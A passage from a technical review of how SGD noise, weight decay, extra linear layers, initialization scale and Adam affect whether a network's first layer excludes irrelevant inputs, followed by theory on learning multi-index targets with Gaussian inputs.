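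The same reasoning applies to deeper linear networks. Their trace contains the sum of squared entries of W1 multiplied by a factor that depends on the later layers. This factor is positive as long as the network responds to at least one relevant input. However, the reasoning only describes the best solution, and SGD may not reach that solution in a practical number of steps.

### The experiment with fifteen inputs

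For their main experiments, Beneventano and colleagues drew 5,000 data points from a standard normal distribution in fifteen dimensions. The targets were the sum of the first five coordinates and the sine of that sum. They shifted each of the ten irrelevant coordinates so that it averaged exactly zero over the dataset.

They then duplicated the dataset, adding a small random number to each label in one copy and subtracting the same number in the other, which gave 10,000 examples. The networks had three hidden layers of fifteen units each and random starting weights from the Kaiming normal scheme, which scales them according to layer width.

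They trained networks from the same starting weights with full-batch gradient descent, with SGD at several batch sizes, and with weight decay. They used learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for the linear target, and 0.1 and 0.2 for the sine. For each SGD setting they plotted the median of ten runs that differed in the order of the examples.

In full-batch training, the norm of the first-layer columns for the irrelevant inputs fell at first and then levelled off at a clearly positive value. Under SGD it kept falling towards zero, faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates. Full-batch training with weight decay also drove it towards zero. The networks had similar losses, and the pattern was the same for four random seeds.

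Beneventano and colleagues report that the speed of the decline was proportional to η/B. The theory for two layers gives this rate per unit of training time, but η²/B per step. Raising the learning rate η from 0.1 to 0.5 would make the decline per step 5 times as fast if the speed is proportional to η/B, and 25 times as fast if it is proportional to η²/B.

Smaller batches can help only up to a limit. When asked in his talk whether a batch size of one would be best, Beneventano said that training then no longer converges, although a run that did converge would find a better solution.

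The Gram matrices of the second and third layers, unlike that of the first, did not separate into a relevant and an irrelevant block. This is expected, because each hidden unit in a fully connected network mixes all the inputs, so no column of W2 or W3 corresponds to a particular input.

### What the paired noise contributes

The duplicated labels cause the lasting oscillation that the theory requires, because they make the dataset a larger version of the pair (1, −1) and (1, 1) from the two-weight model. The label errors cancel exactly over the full dataset, but a small batch usually contains only one copy of an input, so the errors do not cancel within the batch.

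Ordinary label noise would also keep SGD moving, because a network this small could not memorize 5,000 independent errors. But the errors would correlate slightly with the irrelevant inputs by chance. For noise with standard deviation σ, the typical correlation term would be about 0.014σ, so the best fit to the data would have small non-zero coefficients on those inputs. The pairing prevents this. It also means the experiment does not test the cases where the theory predicts failure, such as clean labels that the network can fit exactly.

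The sine target may introduce a larger source of noise. Beneventano and colleagues describe the networks in this experiment as linear too. The sum of five standard normal inputs has a variance of 5, and the best linear prediction of its sine explains only about 7 percent of the target's variance. The other 93 percent acts like label noise, because the residuals never vanish. If the networks were linear, this misfit would have kept SGD moving even without noisy labels, and a similar loss across networks would mean only that they all fitted the sine badly.

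### Why the proof fails for ReLU units

In a linear network, the later layers treat every example the same way, so the error on the relevant inputs, multiplied by an irrelevant input, averages to zero in the update of W1. A ReLU unit receives a gradient only from the examples on which it is active, and over those examples the product may not average to zero.

Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and a ReLU unit has a weight vector of length one, with weight w_j on the irrelevant input x_j. If w_j is positive, the unit is active more often when x_j is positive. The average of x_j over all examples, counting it as zero when the unit is inactive, is about 0.4w_j. Suppose also that the network's predictions are too low by 0.5 on every example and that the unit has a positive output weight v. One full-batch step adds about 0.2ηvw_j to w_j, so the weight on the irrelevant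 input grows. If the predictions were too high instead, the weight would shrink.

Beneventano and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points. Their relevant parts are large and opposite, and their irrelevant parts are small and equal. Each hidden unit is active on only one of the points, so the terms that would cancel in a linear network affect different units and do not cancel. They also show that the problem fades as the fit improves. If the relevant part of the network already computes the target exactly, the next training step cannot increase the irrelevant weights. But that step may change other weights and disturb the fit again, so the result does not prove that the irrelevant weights converge to zero.

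A ReLU network can also fit all its training data exactly while its first layer has nonzero weights on irrelevant inputs. In one case of a construction in the paper, the network has two inputs, first-layer rows (−1, 0), (1, −1/2) and (1, 1/2), and output weights −1, 1/2 and 1/2. The target is x1, and the network outputs exactly x1 whenever |x2| is smaller than 2|x1|. If all the training examples lie in that region and their labels are clean, every residual is zero and neither SGD nor full-batch training changes the weights. Outside the region, the output depends on x2. For example, at (0, 1) the target is 0 and the network outputs 0.25.

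In the experiments with ReLU networks, smaller batches again made the relevant inputs stand out more clearly in the first-layer Gram matrix, but only some rows of W1 lost their irrelevant weights as in a linear network. Beneventano and colleagues attribute the weights that remained to hidden units whose active examples are unbalanced in the irrelevant inputs. A few units can account for most of the remaining weight on an irrelevant input, so interpreting such a network requires looking at individual rows as well as column norms.

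If an input is zero in every example, the gradient of the data loss with respect to its first-layer weights is also zero. Those weights therefore keep their starting values in both linear and ReLU networks, whatever the batch size, unless weight decay shrinks them toward zero.

### Other evidence on noise and irrelevant inputs

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment with fifteen inputs. The closest evidence comes from research on sparse solutions, which use few inputs or few features. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) show that one step of SGD is equivalent to a full-batch step with noise added to the labels. The variance of this noise is proportional to the current training loss, so the noise disappears if the network fits its data perfectly. Large steps can prevent a perfect fit by making the weights bounce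 between the sides of a valley in the loss. The noise then persists even if the actual labels have none, at least until the learning rate falls.

Andriushchenko and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem about training two-layer diagonal linear networks with label noise. Under suitable conditions, the coefficients on inputs that the sparsest solution does not use decay exponentially to zero. The other coefficients fluctuate around their correct values, and lowering the learning rate later removes the fluctuations. But each coefficient is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight, so a coefficient of zero does not show that the first layer excludes the input.

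Their extension to ReLU networks is a conjecture that the noise favours hidden units that are active on few training examples, which is a different kind of sparsity. Such a unit could still put large weights on irrelevant inputs, so finding sparse activity would not show that the network ignores those inputs.

*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) reports that, in sparse regression experiments, adding label noise during the first 1,000 steps led to a solution that generalized much better, although the training loss fell more slowly. Too much noise could considerably slow the improvement on new data or prevent convergence. This agrees with the two-weight model, in which strong noise can erase the weight on a weakly relevant input.

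Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, find that weight decay is essential to SGD's tendency to produce low-rank weight matrices, which casts doubt on how much noise can do alone. Poggio co-authored both this paper and the one on the fifteen-input task. The results are compatible, because having low rank is different from excluding inputs. For example, a matrix whose rows are all (1, 1) has rank one and weights both inputs equally. But the results on the fifteen-input task are not evidence that mini-batch noise reduces the rank of every layer.

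*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) proves a related result for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay and a vanishing amount of added noise. The incoming weights and biases of the hidden units collapse onto a finite number of directions. The maximum number of directions depends on how many ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. For 5,000 points in fifteen dimensions, there are more than 10^40 ways, so the bound is of little use for a task of that size. The theorem also doesn't imply that the directions exclude irrelevant inputs.

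### Training with Adam

These results all concern SGD or its noisy variants, but many networks are trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight to the recent size of its gradients. Li and colleagues show that Adam with label noise minimizes a different measure of curvature than SGD does. It reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries instead of the sum of the entries themselves.

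In a diagonal linear network with two layers, let u_j and v_j be the two weights for input j, and let each input have a mean square of one. SGD then minimizes the sum of u_j² + v_j² over all inputs, and Adam minimizes the sum of |u_j| + |v_j|. For an irrelevant input, both sums are smallest when both weights are zero, so label noise should drive the first-layer weights of irrelevant inputs to zero under either optimizer.

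SGD and Adam differ in how they divide a coefficient among inputs that could serve equally well. If β_j is the product u_jv_j, the smallest possible penalty per input is 2|β_j| for SGD and 2√|β_j| for Adam. Splitting a coefficient of 1 equally between two inputs leaves the total penalty at 2 for SGD but raises it from 2 to about 2.8 for Adam. Adam is therefore more strongly biased toward using few inputs, and in experiments by Li and colleagues it recovered a sparse target from less data than SGD did.

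This advantage depends on the target being sparse in individual coordinates. In deep matrix factorization, where the aim is to find a matrix of low rank, Adam did no better than SGD. Li and colleagues suggest that Adam's measure of curvature does not favour low rank. Extrapolating from these simpler models, Adam might find the five relevant inputs in the sine task but be less likely to reduce them to the single direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0). An experiment could test this directly by tracking the irrelevant columns of a fully connected network under Adam, with and without label noise.

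## ReLU networks under weight decay, added linear layers and different starting scales

Sampling noise clears the first layer only while residuals remain, and in ReLU networks it clears only some of the rows. Weight decay shrinks every weight at every step, whether or not the network fits its data, so a first-layer weight stays away from zero only if the gradient of the data loss keeps counteracting the decay.

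### What weight decay guarantees

Weight decay enforces exclusion in any network where the input enters only through W1, whatever its depth and activation. Suppose training has reached a point where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, and the network's function f does not change along some unit direction v. Replacing W1 with W1(I − εvv^T) removes a small fraction ε of the first layer's weight on v. The new network computes f(x − ε(v·x)v), which equals f(x), so the data loss stays the same while the penalty falls at the rate λ|W1v|². Because the gradient is zero, no small change to the weights can lower the penalized loss at first order, so W1v must be zero.

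The first layer then puts no weight on any direction that doesn't affect f, and its row space equals the relevant subspace of f. This is exclusion in its strong form, but only with respect to the learned function. The argument doesn't show that f and the target depend on the same directions, or how long training takes to settle.

Beneventano and colleagues make a stronger claim in their Proposition 3. It states that with any positive weight decay, both full-batch gradient descent and SGD learn the target's support in the first layer at exponential speed, in linear and ReLU networks, if the learning rate is small enough for stable training. It also states that they do not do so without weight decay.

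In a linear network with weight decay, each full-batch step multiplies an irrelevant weight by 1 − ηa E[x_j²] − ηλ, where weight decay contributes the −ηλ. The weight therefore shrinks by the fraction ηλ at every step even when the later layers no longer use its hidden unit and a is zero.

For ReLU networks, the proof covers only inputs that are zero in every example, such as the corner pixels in a set of scanned digits. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight from input j to unit i is the batch average of δ_i x_j, where δ_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's summed input. If x_j is always zero, this average is also zero, and only weight decay can change the weight. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and weight decay of λ = 0.001, the weight halves in about 6,900 steps and falls to 1 percent of its starting value in about 46,000.

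For other irrelevant inputs, the claim about ReLU networks is false in general. As a counterexample, take a dataset with the value 0 at the origin and the value 1 at (cos φ, sin φ) and (−cos φ, sin φ). The function |x1|/cos φ fits it exactly using only x1, so x2 is irrelevant by the definition that Beneventano and colleagues use for ReLU networks. With φ = 20 degrees, a network that computes this function needs a sum of squared weights of at least 4.26, while a network whose two units point toward the two examples with value 1 can fit the data with a sum of only 4. When λ is small, the best network under weight decay therefore gives x2 about 36 percent of the weight it gives x1. Its first layer correctly shows that the network responds to x2, even though the target does not depend on x2.

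### Weight decay compared with sampling noise

The two-weight model f(x) = abx allows a direct comparison. Near a solution, noise of variance σ² in the labels reduces the imbalance between the layers at a rate of about η²σ²/B per step when x = 1. Weight decay reduces it at a rate of 2ηλ. The two rates are equal when

λ = ησ²/(2B).

With η = 0.1, σ = 1 and batches of ten, sampling noise is therefore about as effective as weight decay with λ = 0.005. With batches of 1,000, it is only as effective as λ = 0.00005, so even weak weight decay would have a much larger effect.

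Weight decay also shrinks the weights on relevant inputs. In the two-weight model with half the squared error, the penalized solution has ab = β − λ when the target product β is greater than λ. If β is smaller than λ, both weights go to zero. For a weak signal with β = 0.04, the product is 0.03 when λ = 0.01 and zero when λ = 0.05.

Depth increases the risk that weight decay drives all the weights to zero. In a chain of three or more weights, the output near zero is a product of at least three small numbers, while the penalty is quadratic in them. If the weights start small enough, shrinking them reduces the penalty more than it worsens the fit, and the network collapses to zero, however strong the signal. In one experiment by Tansley and colleagues, with λ = 0.01 and a target built from the bell-shaped function exp(−x²), all the weights tended to zero and the network did not learn the target.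 An empty column in a network trained with strong weight decay is therefore weak evidence that the input is irrelevant, unless the network also fits its data well.

### How fast the imbalance decays

Without weight decay, training in very small steps conserves the imbalance between adjacent linear layers. To see what weight decay changes, let M be the gradient of the data loss with respect to the product W2W1. The layers then follow

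dW1/dt = −W2^T M − λW1 and dW2/dt = −M W1^T − λW2.

The data loss contributes the same terms, −W2^T M W1^T − W1 M^T W2, to the rates of change of both W1W1^T and W2^T W2. These terms cancel in the difference D = W1W1^T − W2^T W2, which leaves dD/dt = −2λD and therefore

D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0).

Tansley and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Kobayashi and colleagues. It requires that no activation function separates the two layers.

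A weaker version holds for each ReLU unit in a network without such linear pairs. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, so the data loss changes the squared lengths of both sets of weights at the same rate. If weight decay also applies to the bias, the difference between these squared lengths decays as e^(−2λt). But this does not constrain the entries of D that compare different units.

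With λ = 0.001, the imbalance halves in 347 units of time and falls to 1 percent of its initial value in 2,303. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so a smaller learning rate requires proportionally more steps.

| Learning rate | Steps to halve the imbalance | Steps to reach 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,500 | 23,000 |
| 0.001 | 350,000 | 2.3 million |
| 0.0001 | 3.5 million | 23 million |

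These times are long even for small experiments. Tansley and colleagues trained on 2,048 examples in batches of 64 with a learning rate of 0.0001, so their 60,000 passes through the data took 1.92 million steps. Without momentum, that many steps would leave 68 percent of the imbalance when λ = 0.001 and 2 percent when λ = 0.01. However, they used momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past updates to each new one. Their momentum setting of 0.9 gives each step roughly ten times the effect, so λ = 0.001 is enough to reduce the imbalance to about 2 percent.

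For a linear network with one hidden layer and a single output, balance implies strong exclusion. If v is the vector of output weights, balance means W1W1^T = vv^T, which has rank one. Every row of W1 is then a multiple of the network's coefficient vector, so the first layer identifies the relevant direction of f as well as its support.

### Singular values of a trained ReLU layer

In an experiment published in October 2025, Tansley and colleagues tested whether the first layer of an ordinary ReLU network takes on the low-dimensional structure of its target. The inputs had twenty coordinates, each uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. The target was a sum of ReLU units applied to linear combinations of these coordinates. A rank-five matrix determined the combinations, so the relevant subspace had five dimensions.

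They trained networks with two to five layers and 64 units per hidden layer on 2,048 or 8,192 examples, using SGD with momentum and λ = 0.001. They computed the singular values of W1^T W1 and of the target's AGOP, divided each set by its largest value, and plotted them together. The target's AGOP has only five non-zero singular values. At every depth, the singular values of the first layer reflected this low-rank structure, and did so more accurately with 8,192 examples than with 2,048.

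A first layer with 64 units and twenty inputs satisfies containment trivially, but the drop after the fifth singular value shows that the layer gives most of its weight to about five directions. The plot does not show whether these are the target's five directions, which would require measuring the angle between the two subspaces. Plotting W1^T W1 also makes the drop look sharper, because its singular values are the squares of those of W1. A direction that W1 stretches a tenth as much as the most stretched direction appears in the plot at one hundredth of the largest value.

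Tansley and colleagues attribute the improvement to more data helping the network learn the target's structure. But if the number of passes stays the same, a larger dataset also means more steps of weight decay. If this experiment used the same learning rate and number of passes as their other SGD runs, training on 8,192 examples took four times as many steps as with the smaller dataset. In a direction that receives no gradient from the data, the initial weights' contribution to W1^T W1 would then shrink to about 2 percent of its starting value with the smaller dataset and about 0.00002 percent with the larger one. Training both networks for the same number of steps could separate the two explanations.

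The experiment also included no networks trained without weight decay. It shows that ReLU networks trained this way can develop a nearly low-rank first layer, but not how much of this is due to weight decay.

### Linear layers make functions of few directions cheaper

Weight decay removes first-layer weight that the network does not use, but the network may still use directions that the target ignores. Parkinson and colleagues studied a change to the architecture that discourages this. They put extra linear layers between the input and a single ReLU layer:

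f(x) = a^T [W_(L−1) ⋯ W2 W1 x + b]_+ + c,

where the subscript + denotes the ReLU. With L = 2, this is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. A larger L does not enlarge the set of functions the network can represent, because the product of the linear layers is just another matrix W. It does change which functions are cheap, when the cost of a function is the smallest sum of squared weights (without biases) that produces it, divided by L.

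The reason lies in how a product shares its size among its factors. If W has singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, the cheapest way to write it as a product of L − 1 matrices has a sum of squared weights of

(L − 1) × Σ σ_k^(2/(L−1)).

With one linear layer, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same weight decay penalty, 2, as a matrix with singular values √2 and 0. With more layers, the penalty per layer stays at 2 for the first matrix but falls for the second, to 1.41 with two layers, 1.26 with three and 1.09 with eight. As the number of layers grows, the penalty per layer approaches the matrix's rank, the number of non-zero singular values.

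Parkinson and colleagues extend this from matrices to functions. Let R_L(f) be the cost of f with L layers, and let r be the dimension of its relevant subspace. Then

R_L(f) ≤ r^((L−2)/L) × R_2(f)^(2/L).

R_2, the value of R_L without extra linear layers, is low for smooth functions and high for functions with many sharp bends. It affects R_L less as L grows, and a matching lower bound shows that R_L(f) approaches r, the number of directions f depends on. So if two functions depend on different numbers of directions, the one that depends on fewer has the lower R_L once L is large enough, even if it is much less smooth.

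This preference can also select the wrong function. In one example, 32 data points come from the target [x1]_+ − [x2]_+, which depends on two directions and has R_2 = 2. A jagged function of one direction also passes through all 32 points, but Parkinson and colleagues estimate its R_2 at about 287.5. If the inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants, their bounds imply that the jagged function has a lower R_L than the target from L = 19 onward. A network that minimized R_L at those depths would miss a relevant direction, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend tuning the number of linear layers.

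The bounds are too loose to predict how many layers a network needs in practice. One corollary gives a depth at which the function that fits the data with the smallest weight norm has at most r singular values above a threshold. A function's singular values here are the square roots of the eigenvalues of its AGOP, with the AGOP averaged over all inputs. For a target with r = 2 and R_2 = 2 and a threshold of 0.001, that depth is 37 layers. In the paper's experiments, nine layers or fewer were enough to find low-dimensional functions.

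These experiments used twenty inputs, targets with one or two relevant directions, between 64 and 2,048 training examples, and four levels of label noise, including zero. Parkinson and colleagues chose the depth and the strength of weight decay on separate validation data. For comparison, they trained networks without extra linear layers and tuned their weight decay the same way.

The networks with linear layers needed fewer examples to predict well on new inputs from the training range and on inputs from a range twice as wide. The smaller singular values of their AGOP were often many orders of magnitude lower than in the networks without linear layers, and the AGOP's strongest directions were closer to the true subspace. With a little label noise and a well-chosen depth, the number of singular values above 0.001 almost always equalled the true number of directions and was never lower.

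Both groups of networks used weight decay, so these results show that weight decay alone often left the learned function sensitive to irrelevant directions. Parkinson and colleagues measured the AGOP of the whole network, not W1. But once training with weight decay has converged, W1 excludes every direction that f ignores, so W1 has lower rank when f depends on fewer directions. The theory covers only networks with one ReLU layer and solutions with the lowest or nearly the lowest cost, and it does not show that gradient descent finds these solutions.

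### Restricting the number of directions

A more direct approach is to give the first layer only as many rows as there are relevant directions. The architecture guarantees that the row space of W1 contains the relevant subspace of f. If both have dimension r, they must be equal, so no penalty or noise is necessary.

Xu and Yu (2025), in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, develop this idea for regression. Sufficient dimension reduction, a branch of statistics, looks for a few linear combinations of the inputs that keep all the information about the output. The smallest subspace that suffices to predict the average output is called the central mean subspace, and it is the relevant subspace of the average of y given x. Their network begins with a linear layer whose r rows are perpendicular and have unit length, followed by an ordinary ReLU network.

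Their first theorem shows that, if the later layers are large enough, the network with the lowest expected squared error has a first layer whose rows span exactly the central mean subspace. The theorem requires the target to be reasonably smooth and r to be known. It also requires any wrong subspace to lose at least some minimum positive amount of information about the target, which can depend on how wrong the subspace is. This condition excludes, for example, a constant target, which a network can fit with any first layer.

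The proof shows that using the wrong subspace leaves some variation in the target that no later layer can explain, which adds more than some amount t to the squared error. A large enough ReLU network using the right subspace can bring the added error below t/4, so the best network cannot use the wrong subspace. A second theorem shows that the subspace found from a finite sample converges to the true one as the sample grows, if training finds the lowest possible training error and the depth increases at a suitable rate with the number of examples. Neither theorem shows that SGD reaches such a minimum.

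If r is unknown, Xu and Yu suggest a first layer with as many rows as inputs. They then claim only containment, which any square first-layer matrix of full rank satisfies trivially. The title of their paper therefore applies only to networks whose first layer already has the right rank.

They did observe alignment without a rank limit in one small test. The target was (x1 − 2x2)³ plus a little noise, with ten inputs between 0 and 1. They limited the first layer's rank to each value from one to ten, where ten is no restriction. In every case, the layer's strongest direction was close to the true one. This is evidence of alignment but not of exclusion, since the layer could still put considerable weight on the other nine directions.

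In their main simulations, Xu and Yu gave the network the correct r and compared it with five statistical methods over 100 runs per setting. They measured the distance between the estimated and true subspaces as the Frobenius norm of the difference between their projection matrices. This distance ranges from 0 to √(2r) when r is at most half the input dimension. The table gives average distances for some of the settings.

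| Target | Examples | Relevant directions / inputs | Network | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1⁴ | 100 | 1 / 10 | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| x1⁴ | 200 | 1 / 30 | 0.276 | 0.214 |
| log(x1 + x1x2), low noise | 200 | 2 / 10 | 0.296 | 0.319 |
| log(x1 + x1x2), high noise | 200 | 2 / 10 | 1.197 | 0.367 |
| three directions, with a jump | 200 | 3 / 6 | 0.639 | 1.246 |
| three directions, with a jump | 1,000 | 3 / 6 | 0.075 | 0.554 |

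For a single direction, a distance of 0.135 corresponds to an angle of about 5 degrees. The network did best on the complicated targets with more examples, and poorly on the noisy logarithm, where its distance was 1.197, more than half the maximum of 2. So although a first layer of the right size always identifies some subspace of that size, that subspace may be far from the target's when the examples are few or noisy.

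Xu and Yu also predicted daily temperatures in Seoul from 21 weather variables. They chose the number of directions by cross-validation, which compares the candidates on data held out from training. The restricted network had a test error of 0.602, against 0.774 for an ordinary one. But it used an average of 19.6 directions out of a possible 21, so the improvement may come more from the added linear layer than from the reduction in dimension.

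### Starting scale and separate learning rates

Without weight decay or a restricted first layer, the result depends on the starting weights. For example, suppose a linear network with 64 hidden units and output weights v learns the target y = x1 from twenty independent inputs, each with mean zero and variance one. Full-batch training changes an irrelevant column of W1 only along v, so a random column with 64 entries stays almost the same. Whether the relevant column stands out depends on how large the random columns were at the start and how much the relevant one has to grow. The table gives approximate final norms calculated from the equations of motion, not measured in an experiment.

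| Typical size of first-layer weights at the start | Length of v at the start | Final norm, relevant column | Final norm, irrelevant columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the output weights need to change only slightly to fit the target, and W1 hardly moves. In the second row, the first layer does the learning, but the large output weights amplify its changes so much that a change of 0.1 is enough, and the relevant column ends up barely larger than the random ones. This network also learns about a hundred times faster than the one in the last row, so fast learning doesn't imply a readable first layer.

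The relevant column stands out most from the irrelevant ones when both layers start small. Even then, the irrelevant columns keep their starting weights, and the relevant column stands out only because it has grown larger. Standard starting weights are often too large for this to happen. PyTorch's default scheme, which Tansley and colleagues used for their unbalanced networks, gives each column in a layer of this shape a starting norm of about 1.03. In a balanced network that computes x1, the relevant column has a norm of 1, so the irrelevant columns would be about as large.

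The layers in the last row start at matching scales but are not balanced, because W1W1^T has many non-zero eigenvalues and vv^T has only one. For a linear network with a single output to start exactly balanced, W1 would need to have rank one. All of its rows would then share one direction, training would have to turn that direction toward the target's, and exclusion would follow without weight decay. For networks with several outputs from their linear part, Tansley and colleagues constructed balanced starts by giving every linear layer the same singular values and matching the singular vectors of adjacent layers. Ordinary random starts do not have these properties.

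Separate learning rates for the two layers have a similar effect to different starting scales. If η1 and η2 are the rates for W1 and v, training in small steps conserves

|v|²/η2 − (sum of squared entries of W1)/η1.

In the third row of the table, making η1 a hundred times η2 raises the final norm of the relevant column from 0.79 to about 1.0, because nearly all the learning then happens in the first layer. Making η2 a hundred times η1 lowers the norm to about 0.3. The norms of the irrelevant columns stay near 0.08 in both cases. A higher learning rate for the first layer can therefore make the relevant inputs stand out more, but it cannot remove random weights that the output layer already cancels.

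Weight decay removes the weights on irrelevant inputs and gradually erases the effect of the starting scale. Beneventano and colleagues found that, without weight decay, the solution reached by full-batch training depended strongly on the starting weights, and that this dependence weakened as they reduced the batch size. In ReLU networks, small starting weights are less effective at keeping irrelevant weights small than the table suggests, because errors on the relevant inputs can make the irrelevant weights grow during training.

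## Gaussian inputs and a few hidden directions: when the first layer finds them at all

The fifteen-input task hardly tests alignment, because with so few inputs even random weights overlap the target noticeably. With thousands of inputs, that initial overlap is too small to notice, and the first layer may never turn towards the relevant subspace. Theorists study this problem with multi-index targets on independent standard normal inputs. These inputs are distributed the same way in every direction, so only the labels carry information about the subspace.

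### How little a random start overlaps the target

A random unit vector w in d dimensions typically has an overlap (inner product) of about 1/√d with a fixed unit vector u, because the squared overlaps of w with d perpendicular unit vectors sum to 1 and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The typical overlap is 0.26 with fifteen inputs, an angle of 75 degrees, and 0.01 with 10,000 inputs, an angle of 89.4 degrees.

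The literature calls recovery weak if the overlap stays above some positive constant as d grows, and strong if it approaches one. Weak recovery can leave most of a hidden unit's squared weight in irrelevant directions, as with an overlap of 0.5, which leaves three quarters there.

### What the first step adds

Suppose that the network's output starts at zero, which researchers arrange by pairing each hidden unit with a copy that has the opposite output weight. For half the squared error, the first step then adds to a unit's weight vector w a multiple of the batch average of

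y σ'(w·x) x,

where σ' is the slope of the activation function. For standard normal inputs, integration by parts splits the expected value of this term into two pieces. One is the average of σ'(w·x) times the target's gradient, which lies in the relevant subspace because every gradient of the target does. The other is a multiple of w itself. On average, then, the step adds nothing new outside the relevant subspace.

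A finite batch, however, adds noise to the gradient, because each example contributes a multiple of its own input vector, which points mostly in irrelevant directions. After averaging over n examples, this noise has length on the order of √(d/n). The first layer turns towards the relevant subspace only if the gradient's component in that subspace is large enough relative to the noise, and that component's size depends on the target.

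### The information exponent

The Hermite polynomials measure that size. The first four are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. For a standard normal z, the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The k-th Hermite coefficient of a function g is the average product of g(z) and the k-th polynomial. The information exponent ℓ is the smallest k ≥ 1 with a nonzero coefficient.

Suppose the target is a single-index function g(u·x), and a hidden unit's weight vector has length one and overlap m with u. The average of the target times the unit's output is a sum of terms proportional to m^k, one for each k at which both g and the activation function have a non-zero Hermite coefficient. The slope of this sum in m pulls the unit towards u. For small m, the slope's leading term is proportional to m^(ℓ−1), where ℓ is the smallest positive k in the sum. With d inputs and a random start, m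 is about d^(−1/2), so m^(ℓ−1) is about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2). For 10,000 inputs, this is of order 1 for ℓ = 1, 0.01 for ℓ = 2 and one millionth for ℓ = 4.

The sine of the sum of five inputs is an easy target in this sense. In terms of the standardized sum z, it is sin(√5 z). Its first coefficient is the average of z sin(√5 z), which is √5 e^(−5/2), or about 0.18. Since this is not zero, ℓ = 1.

The target z²e^(−z²) is a hard example. Its first and third coefficients vanish by symmetry. The second also vanishes because it is the average of z⁴e^(−z²) minus the average of z²e^(−z²), and both averages equal 1/(3√3). The fourth is about −0.26, so ℓ = 4. No linear or quadratic function of the inputs correlates with this target, although one direction determines it.

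When ℓ is at least 2, yx averages to zero in every direction. All inputs would then count as irrelevant under the definition that Beneventano and colleagues use for linear networks, so their theorems are uninformative about such targets.

### One very large step

In *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) asked how large a batch must be for a single step to align the first layer with the relevant directions. They trained the first layer with the output weights fixed, then fitted the output weights. For a target with information exponent ℓ (called the leap index when there are several relevant directions), the batch must be of order d^ℓ. If it is smaller by any fixed power of d, the share of each unit's weight that lies in the relevant subspace vanishes as d grows.

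This power arises because the relevant part of the first step has size about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2) and the noise about √(d/n), and the two are equal when n = d^ℓ. The learning rate also has to grow as d^((ℓ−1)/2), so that the small relevant part isn't negligible compared with the starting weights. With 1,000 inputs, the batch needs on the order of a thousand examples for ℓ = 1, a million for ℓ = 2 and a billion for ℓ = 3.

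With a batch of order d, a gradient step can reveal only one direction, because only the first Hermite coefficient rises above the noise. When there are several relevant directions, this coefficient is a vector (the average gradient of the target), and every hidden unit receives a multiple of it. When ℓ = 2, the leading coefficient is a matrix, which the step multiplies by each unit's random weights. Different units then move in different relevant directions, and together they can span the subspace.

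Dandi and colleagues checked this with 40 hidden units on targets that summed one Hermite polynomial over two directions. They used 512² examples for 512 inputs and 128³ examples for 128 inputs. When the polynomial had degree 1, all units turned toward the same direction regardless of the batch size. The units learned both directions for higher-degree polynomials once the batch reached order d^ℓ, where d is the number of inputs and ℓ is the polynomial's degree.

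### Which directions further steps can reach

More steps help with some targets. Dandi and colleagues proved that, with a fresh batch of order d at each step, the first layer can learn a new direction if the target has a linear part in that direction when the directions already learned are held fixed. Their theorem covers polynomial targets and polynomial activation functions whose degree is at least that of the target.

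For example, the first step on x1 + x1x2 finds x1. With x1 fixed, the target is linear in x2 with slope x1, so the next step finds x2. On x1 + x2x3, training finds only x1, because fixing x1 does not make x2x3 linear in x2 or x3.

A change of sign can decide the outcome. Let s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2. Then

- x1 + x2 + x1² − x2² = s + st
- x1 + x2 + x1² + x2² = s + s²/2 + t²/2.

In both cases the first step finds the direction of s. The first target is then linear in t, so the next step finds the direction of t. The second target depends on t only through its square, so no fixed number of steps with batches of order d will find the direction of t. In this second case, the columns for x1 and x2 would both stand out, so the first layer would show the support correctly but miss half of the relevant subspace.

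How much a failure to align hurts prediction depends on the number of hidden units. If that number stays fixed as d grows and the output weights stay bounded, the network cannot predict better than the best function of the directions its first layer has learned. A network whose width grows with d can do better, because its random first-layer weights still carry information about every input. Dandi and colleagues showed this on x1 + x1x2 with 256 inputs. After one step, the first layer had aligned only with x1, but the fitted output weights also captured the x1x2 part. The network's output therefore depended on x2, even though the first layer gave x2 no more weight than it gave the irrelevant inputs.

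### Fewer steps or fewer examples

A sequence of small steps can align the first layer with far fewer examples in total than one enormous step, because each small gain in overlap strengthens the next gradient. *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) works out the trade-off between batch size and number of steps for SGD that uses each example only once. For ℓ above 2, weak recovery takes about d^(ℓ−1) examples at any batch size up to d^(ℓ/2). Within that limit, a batch ten times as large needs a tenth of the steps, provided the learning rate grows in proportion.

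Once the batch size exceeds d^(ℓ/2), larger batches use more data without reducing the number of steps. The table applies the formulas to 100 inputs and ℓ = 4, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last row shows the single very large step.

| Examples per step | Steps | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10,000,000 |
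| 100,000,000 | 1 | 100,000,000 |

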